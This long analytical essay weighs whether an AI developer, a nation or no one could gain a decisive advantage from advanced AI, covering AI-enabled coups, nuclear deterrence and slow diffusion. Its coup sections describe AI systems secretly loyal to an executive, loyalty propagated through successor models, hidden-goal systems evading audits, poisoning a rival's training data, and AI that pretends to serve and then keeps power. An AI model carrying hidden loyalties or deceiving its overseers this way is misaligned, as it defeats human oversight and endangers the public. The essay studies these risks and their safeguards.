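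Ordinary plotters still have to recruit that tenth, and afterwards they need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually handed power back because too much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters at both stages. They mean systems that surpass the best experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design and can also control robots. They regarded such systems as far beyond anything that existed when they wrote.

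The argument begins with AI staff who are openly loyal to one leader. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with systems that follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for wider ethical limits, but management replies that these would slow the work. The systems will then carry out harmful instructions that no law forbids. An army might make a similar mistake if, in a crisis, it rushed to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state before anyone had decided what they should do when the two conflict.

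Openly loyal AI systems in the army would help a president more than a developer's chief executive, who has no place in the chain of command. Such systems would be most useful to the chief executive inside his company, where they could replace colleagues who might refuse an order or report it. He could then tell his AI staff to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the army bought weapons whose control systems were loyal to him too.

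Researchers have already built small examples of systems that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought concedes that today's versions are crude and easy to discover, and that making one takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But it worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or that the company will not show them enough of its training data and code. Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding it.

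Buying AI systems from several suppliers would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the systems secretly loyal to him if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An army could train the other 90% to defend the lawful government, but those systems would have to decide which side was lawful, and both sides would probably claim to be.

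A plotter might not need loyal systems in the army if he alone had access to the best AI. Forethought expects that fewer companies will be able to afford the best models, and that fewer people inside each company will be able to use them without restrictions. Developers already hold some abilities back for safety. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Limiting access is a sensible way to keep these abilities from criminals, but if only a few executives had access, outsiders would have no equal system to defend themselves with.

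These conditions lead to a coup by different paths, and some of them suit a developer better than others:

| Path to a coup | What the plotter needs | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the army's systems to act | Weapons that put one leader's orders above the law | Yes | Head of state or senior officer |
| Activate a hidden loyalty | Systems that have passed the army's tests while serving someone else | Yes | Head of an AI developer |
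| Hack the army's systems | Far better hacking abilities than the defenders | Yes | Anyone with exclusive access |
| Build a private force in secret | AI for weapons design, plus robots and factories | No | Head of an AI developer, or a senior official |
| Remove checks on power gradually | AI for political strategy, propaganda and surveillance | No | Head of state |

The commercial and political arguments combine if the developer can use its wealth and technology to build a private force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, invents years' worth of new technology in months, and raises trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The company's chief executive then orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

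According to the report, a government might see the factories and not be alarmed, because a plant that makes ordinary robots could switch to weapons later. That is plausible, but the plan still depends on the government waiting until the company is strong enough to fight. A hidden loyalty in the army's AI would not require the company to own any factories, but the army would have to give AI control of a great deal of force, and every inspection would have to miss the loyalty.

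### Billions of copies

The size of the AI workforce makes these plans seem possible. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equal to a human worker. Each copy could work around the clock all year, about five times a person's working hours, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

The estimate of billions of copies depends on the AI needing no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, and on the company being able to afford the computers. Both assumptions could be badly wrong. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, and if an AI system needed a thousand times as much computation as assumed, there would be millions of copies instead of billions. A few million tireless experts could still plan a campaign or search for weaknesses in military software. But the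 estimate only covers how many copies computers could run, so it doesn't show that the copies would have factories or guns.

They would also need robots for physical work. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. It acknowledges that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

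More computers would not help the chief executive if the AI systems only pretended to serve him. They might carry out the coup and then keep power themselves. The three authors accept this possibility, which makes an AI-enabled coup resemble an AI takeover.

A successful coup would give the plotter control of a country, which is less than a decisive advantage over the world. *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. Their chances of going further would then depend on how far that country was ahead of the others. A coup in a country with weaker AI would not provide such a lead.

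Forethought's scenarios show how a coup could happen, but not how likely one is. The historical evidence is mixed. According to the report, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, yet military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That record is reassuring as long as armies consist of people, but it is weak evidence about an army of machines, whose loyalties would depend on whoever trained them.

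### Who the developer is

"The developer" might mean the shareholders, the board, the chief executive or the staff, and the two arguments imply that different people would hold the advantage. Commercial success mainly enriches shareholders, many of whom have no say in how the company uses its systems. A coup would benefit whoever can secretly give those systems instructions. This is most likely the chief executive, although a senior engineer with the right passwords might also be able to do it.

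A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that formal authority may count for little. The board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, and the board could not run OpenAI without the people who knew how to build its models. Within five days, the company had agreed to bring Altman back.

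If AI systems did the employees' work, a walkout would matter much less. If the systems followed the board's instructions, the board could dismiss a chief executive even if every employee objected. But a chief executive who controlled the systems could ignore the board, and shareholders would have to hope that a court could enforce their rights against someone who might no longer need their money.

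Some of this automation has begun. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures suggest that a company could lose the protection of having many people involved before anyone decides to give it up. They do not mean that a quarter of the researchers have become unnecessary, because people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

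Forethought proposes several ways to preserve that protection. Different human teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. Companies should log what executives do with the most powerful models and train their systems not to help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. A powerful chief executive could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing safeguards would be harder once other people had come to rely on them, and that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity happened to arise. The second reply doesn't apply to someone who has planned the coup from the start.

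### A company with an army

A company has governed a country before, though no AI developer has. Merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the 19th century, Singh and Reuel note, it had a private army and a system of government, and it collected taxes. Its troops under Robert Clive had defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, after Clive conspired with one of the ruler's commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax, and by the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

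It is also hard to say who "the Company" was. Its directors sat in London, and a letter to Calcutta could take six months to arrive. Clive and other employees in India started wars and made private fortunes that the directors had not authorised. The men who commanded the Company's soldiers often decided what it did, even though the shareholders owned it.

So a company can hold sovereign power. But the East India Company held it in India, where it defeated or made allies of local rulers, and never over the British state. Parliament took its power away in stages over 85 years:

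- In 1773, after the Company had run short of cash and asked for a loan, Parliament lent it the money and tightened supervision of its government in India.
- In 1784 a new law put the Company's political affairs under a government board. The Company had helped to defeat a stricter bill the year before.
- In 1813 Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it made the Company give up trading altogether.
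- In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

Parliament had this much control partly because the Company depended on Britain. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter and sometimes to lend it money, and its directors and many of its shareholders lived under British law. A modern developer is in a similar position if its offices, staff and data centres are in the country whose government it would have to overcome. It could remain in that position for decades even as its wealth and power abroad grew.

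The Company's soldiers could also change employers. When the Crown took over, some of the European troops protested, but they did so to get a discharge or a new enlistment bounty, not on behalf of the directors. AI systems with a hidden loyalty to a chief executive would not change sides for a bounty. They might also be part of the home country's own army, whereas Parliament had an army and navy separate from the Company's.

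## The case that a nation would hold it

A state already has an army, courts and the power to tax, which an AI system or a company would have to acquire. But other states have these too, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. People who expect a nation to gain a decisive advantage have to explain how better AI would let that nation defeat an opponent that can destroy its cities. They also usually assume the government can direct its AI companies, which is a separate question.

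### From better AI to better weapons

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on military research and make a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, time to dig in, and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, or even a lead of a few months if AI improved itself fast enough.

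The Gulf War shows that better technology can outweigh numbers in open battle. It is weaker evidence about world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition only drove its army out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead for safety as well as for power. He argues that with a two-year lead, it could pause for six months to check that it could trust its systems, but with a two-month lead it would not risk pausing. He calls a safety treaty with China fanciful, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other responded.

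According to Mateusz, who examined these arguments at the research group Convergence Analysis, most people who favour a race do not say what the winner should do next. He makes a partial exception for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition could then use its military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive. More and more countries would join to get those benefits, until the remaining adversaries preferred the same bargain to fighting. This plan requires the coalition's members to act together. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and either might have different aims from the United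 States.

Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. A coalition could cooperate with its rivals on pace and still stay ahead of them, but the original plan included expanding quickly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence could make one state supreme, but they think it would be reckless for a state to pursue this. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid, or drones that no other army could stop, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation. Only a strategic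 monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense, and most of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison supports only subnuclear dominance.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has kept to this view. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a later piece in which he and a co-author maintain that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Wang now leads Meta's work on advanced models.

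### What China wants

The argument for hurrying depends on China's abilities and intentions. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He expected China to catch up by stealing algorithms and building faster. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and its AI chips seemed to be only two or three times worse for the money. Events since then have supported his view of China's abilities. Mateusz points to r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was almost as good as OpenAI's o1 and came out only weeks after it.

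There is less evidence about intentions. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted an AI that could dominate the world. AI was a major priority for the party, but the party seemed mostly interested in particular uses, such as industry and the armed forces. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI at or above the human level. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence for its claims about China's intentions.

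In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar view. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

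A secret programme could exist without leaving public evidence. Aschenbrenner also predicted that China would start such an effort only after the Party noticed how fast AI was advancing. But one of the developments he thought would alert it, the early automation of software engineering, has since appeared. If China still shows no sign of racing, that counts somewhat against his forecast. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start racing because it believes the United States already has.

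### The test that a nuclear rival sets

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with enough weapons to make the attacker regret it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs, and at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that this capability limits what even a far stronger country can demand from the country that has it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea. Yet the United States and South Korea cannot make Russia or North Korea give way on anything those governments regard as vital. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) also expects AI's effect on nuclear stability to depend mainly on second-strike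 capabilities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple model of the attacker's choice. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the strike. The strike is worth making only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, victory must be worth more than 910. At 50% the figure falls to 102, and at 90% to about 12. AI could therefore make an attack tempting even if success remained uncertain, provided the attacker believed its own estimate of π.

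The model treats a race to build human-level AI differently, assuming that the loser would have no second strike and that waiting would therefore protect neither side. That assumption would hold if the winner's AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, but whether it could is disputed. If the loser's submarines survive, the loser can still retaliate, and the first part of the model applies to the AI race too.

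To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or stop anyone from giving the order to fire. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so destroying the weapons before launch depends mainly on finding submarines and mobile launchers.

**Submarines.** Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. It could also direct underwater drones. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could keep enough drones and sensors working across such an area, especially in waters an enemy patrols. The defender could jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings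 of a submarine. The attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

Such forecasts depend on how fast research goes. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast by 2030, so twenty years of ordinary progress would take two. Navies cannot replace their fleets that quickly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects the class to serve until late in the century. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and even a century of research might not make submarines easy to detect. But if it did, the Columbia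 class would be out of date within a few years of entering service.

**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these, because governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read. China has also shown its launchers at parades, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from pictures. An attacker could destroy a whole area with nuclear warheads without knowing exactly where each truck is, so an AI system that narrowed the search would save warheads for other targets.

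Many of the defences are cheap. A country can hang nets over its roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster, or attack the satellites in a crisis. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, argues that AI could also improve deception. He suspects some of these search problems are too complex for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

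**Missile defence.** An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound. It may be surrounded by decoys that cost less than the interceptors used against them. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from the enemy's missile tests, which the enemy could stage to mislead it.

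Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. That might overcome the cost problem, but the rival would probably see the factories and have time to respond, perhaps with weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a country could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy city.

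**Command systems.** The American network for detecting an attack and ordering a response has more than 150 parts. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and AI would not help an attacker break through the rock. Hacking is more plausible, and Winter-Levy finds its chances of success the hardest to judge. An attacker could not test its methods on the real network without risking discovery, and a successful attack might only delay the response. Even destroying a government may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

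According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in a RAND collection that even superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures.

However, an attacker could combine several imperfect methods. Suppose a rival has 300 missiles. If the attacker destroyed 95% of them on the ground and intercepted 90% of the rest, only one or two would arrive. Many academic specialists would say that no sane government would risk even that. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. So whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on how many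 of its own people a government is prepared to lose, which tests of an AI system cannot measure.

### Whether the defender would know in time

Most of these countermeasures take time, and a country will use them only if it knows that it needs them. A missile shield or an ocean full of sensors would be hard to hide, but a rival would see no sign of an AI system that found launchers in images a government already had. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, using aircraft that collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials did not believe the result. There is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect a breakthrough in AI.

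Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise if AI advances faster than countries adapt. One precedent is the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, though it could never find them all. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

The attacker would also be slow. Its armed forces would have to build the new weapons, change their plans and rehearse. Its leader would then have to trust the AI system. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's locations for every Chinese nuclear weapon, when the only real test would be to start a nuclear war. If the system were wrong about one submarine, the president might not find out until that submarine's missiles had destroyed American cities.

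This evidence suggests nuclear deterrence would probably survive a few years of gradual progress. It is much weaker evidence about a sudden jump to superintelligence, because a superintelligence might use methods no one has thought of. Aschenbrenner mentions remotely switching off all of a rival's warheads. Nobody can rule this out for every future technology, but he gives no reason to think it is possible.

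### Four claims in one argument

Mateusz breaks the argument for racing into four claims:

1. It is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive advantage.
2. If other things were equal, it would be good for the United States to have that advantage first.
3. The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Racing to build it is still America's best choice once other countries have reacted.

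He observes that people usually debate the fourth claim and take the other three for granted. He mainly doubts the third. An AI that could disarm China may be possible in principle but still decades away. Advocates who expect it soon often rely on recursive self-improvement, but nobody knows what would set this off or where it would stop.

To support the second claim, Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detectors to make his rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues share this fear but reply that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. The claim therefore depends on American institutions surviving once the country has the advantage, and an AI-enabled coup is one way they could fail.

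The fourth claim does not follow from the first three. Suppose a race made the United States stronger than China but also caused a war, or left too little time to make the AI safe. The United States would have won and still be worse off than if neither country had raced.

Mateusz also considers what would happen if the third claim were false and the United States got only a temporary lead. It had one over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and did not attack, nor did it attack North Korea in the early 2000s, when that country was about to acquire nuclear weapons. He concludes that if the United States would not use its lead, there is no point in racing for it. That goes too far, because a lead can help a country defend its allies or get a better treaty even if it never attacks. But these ordinary benefits of strength justify much less risk than world domination would.

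### When the stronger side does not get its way

The American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a large technological lead may not bring political control. Winter-Levy uses both examples, and Mateusz adds Iraq. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have only stone-age tools. They have attacked visitors, and outsiders have not found a morally acceptable way to change how they live.

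Vietnam and Afghanistan are better evidence than North Sentinel and Iraq. India forbids visits to North Sentinel and has little to gain from ruling it, so the island mainly shows that a strong country may have no reason to use its strength. In Iraq, the 2003 invasion overthrew the government in about three weeks, and the United States failed when it tried to put a stable one in its place. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States wanted to win and fought for years, but it could not create a friendly government that would survive its departure. It probably could have killed far more people in those wars, but it chose not to.

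One reply is that superintelligence would create a larger and different kind of gap than any in these wars. America grew tired of Vietnam partly because its soldiers were dying there, and they often could not tell enemies from other villagers. Robots could replace the soldiers, and the surveillance that Aschenbrenner fears could identify the enemies. An occupier might then be able to stay indefinitely with little harm to its own citizens.

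Superintelligence would not weaken the moral objections to conquest in the same way. People who did not want foreign rule would still resist it, and the occupier would have to imprison or kill many of them. A government that cared about this might not have a decisive advantage, while a crueller one with the same machines could conquer the world. The examples are therefore a particular problem for Amodei's coalition, whose purpose is to spread democracy, but they offer less reassurance about what a ruthless state could do.

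None of the weaker sides in these wars could destroy an American city, so the examples are evidence about what a winner could do after disarming its enemies, but not about whether it could disarm them.

### Stopping a rival's project before it succeeds

If China believed that an American project was about to end its ability to retaliate, it would have a strong reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each side would know that the other would sabotage any bid for monopoly, so neither would try.

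The paper describes sabotage as a ladder of escalating steps. A country would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or have an insider tamper with the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. A developer could protect its data centre by burying it, but construction might take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. The paper suggests building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each step of the ladder means, and allowing inspections so that no country attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

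Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites would detect it, China could attack it, and a large share of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

Their critics doubt that sabotage would work so reliably. Mateusz notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took years to prepare, and that China has far more skilled engineers than Iran to protect its projects. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless computing. Many leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and it might take that risk again if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

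The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A country knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know when a rival's training run has become dangerous. Attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary model, but by the time the country has proof, the rival may already have the dangerous AI. The country might also prefer to steal the model, because that would close the gap, while an attack would only delay the rival.

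Leaders could start such a war even if AI posed no threat to their deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that merely believing a rival can find one's nuclear weapons may be destabilising. The more persuasively Americans describe the dominance AI will bring, the more reason they give China to stop them. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman have called this conflict the Manhattan trap.

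### How the leader might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". They see two difficulties. A promise that binds a country today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, because other countries would have few ways to punish it. And a government that means the promise may be replaced by one that doesn't, or may change its mind when domination becomes easy.

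These difficulties rule out some familiar signals, such as the unrecoverable spending that countries sometimes use to show they are serious. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack, so it would spend the money too. Its rivals therefore could not tell from the spending whether it was peaceful.

A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its promise should work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. If the United States were strong enough to disarm China, it might also be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack China and the host country at the same time.

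They also propose less drastic steps. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and could reduce the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. More speculatively, engineers might build weapons that can fire only at an attacker, or AI systems that refuse to help with conquest. China would find it very hard to check that such systems worked and that the United States had not hidden others without these limits. An AI system that refused to design weapons might also make a scientific discovery that someone else could turn into a weapon.

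Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. They think such certainty is unlikely. China may doubt that the advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it for conquest, and it may expect to catch up later. A little reassurance might then be enough for it to decide against a war.

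The United States would have to give up, in advance, some of the power it had been racing for. Patell and Guest argue that this would be in its interest if avoiding a war with its rivals is worth more than being able to trample them. It could still use its AI for medicine, industry and defence.

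## The case that no one would hold it

A developer or country can dominate others with AI only if it puts its systems to use before its rivals have similar ones. Some people who expect AI to become very powerful doubt that anyone will manage this. They argue that AI spreads quickly to competitors, who can copy it, buy it or build their own. They also argue that even the leader needs years to reorganise its companies and armed forces around AI, so its head start would run out before it had gained much.

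### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish four processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use, which may require new laws and ways of organising work. Each process has its own limits on its speed, so faster invention does not make the others equally fast.

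Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The large gains came only when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

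Fear of serious mistakes further slows the development and use of AI. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

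Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world, and they expect people using AI to keep up with AI alone at most tasks. They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result does not refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. But it makes the prediction less reassuring, because an AI system looking for human allies could start by asking for things people do not mind giving.

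The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Its argument about offices and hospitals therefore cannot settle whether a country could dominate the world.

### Their answer to the progress of 2026

AI systems have improved greatly since the essay came out. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after it, does not treat this as evidence against the essay's view, explaining that the essay predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that test scores can hardly count for or against the view, which has to be judged by evidence about how people use AI.

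In July 2026, Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in Seoul about his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an AI agent scores 70%. If it succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a company could safely give it those tasks. If it fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, someone would have to check all its work. A general planning to destroy every enemy missile at once could not use the second kind of agent.

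He also argued that recursive self-improvement would not automatically lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. And AI is still much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at creative ones. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from unpublished work, and the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly concludes that AI is helping to improve AI but that this will not cause a sudden takeoff.

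Narayanan claims only that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor accept in a footnote to their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens. This exception is large because most people who expect a decisive advantage expect recursive self-improvement to produce it.

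### How the United States overtook Britain

The same newsletter names the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as an influence. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding finds that the countries that rose during industrial revolutions were better at spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, throughout their economies. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry and keeping the profits.

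In his case from the late 19th century, Germany should have come out ahead if new industries had decided the matter. Its universities led the world in chemistry, and by 1914 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States still depended heavily on European science, but it led in using machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. Government armouries had helped develop these methods for making guns, and mechanics then took them to the makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

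Britain knew about the American methods. In the 1850s it sent officials to inspect American factories and bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield. But the methods spread less widely through its economy than through America's. Ding attributes much of the American success to colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and to those engineers' agreement on common sizes for parts such as screws. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that by 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Britain and Germany combined.

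This took decades, even though machine tools could be used to make better machine tools. It also gave the United States no decisive advantage, since the country had the largest economy in the world but still could not tell the other great powers what to do. The comparison with AI is limited because Ding studied only three industrial revolutions, and in all of them people had to learn the new methods, whereas a new copy of an AI system already has the skills of the original.

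Ding's theory also allows for a winner, though not necessarily the inventor. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* applies this reasoning to the present, arguing that as good models become cheap and abundant, the advantage will pass to whichever country uses them best across its economy.

### A sceptic who believes in AI

In January 2026 Sam Roggeveen, who runs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, asked in its article *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* whether AI development has a finish line. He quoted at length Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book about China and the United States. Wang calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" and not of AI.

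Wang (2025), in *2025 letter*, argues that Chinese developers are close enough to follow if an American one reaches superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no reason why the United States should keep its monopoly, when it could not keep the one it had on the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is even harder to contain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the core techniques for building AI are well known. (Advanced chips are hard to get too, but anyone with a copy of a finished model needs far fewer of them.)

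Wang thinks the larger contest is over who can use AI. China has far more factories than the United States and more electricity to run them. He suggests that Americans may use AI to produce more presentations and lawsuits while China uses it to produce more drones and munitions. If he is right about the factories, a country could gain a great deal of military power from AI without having the best model.

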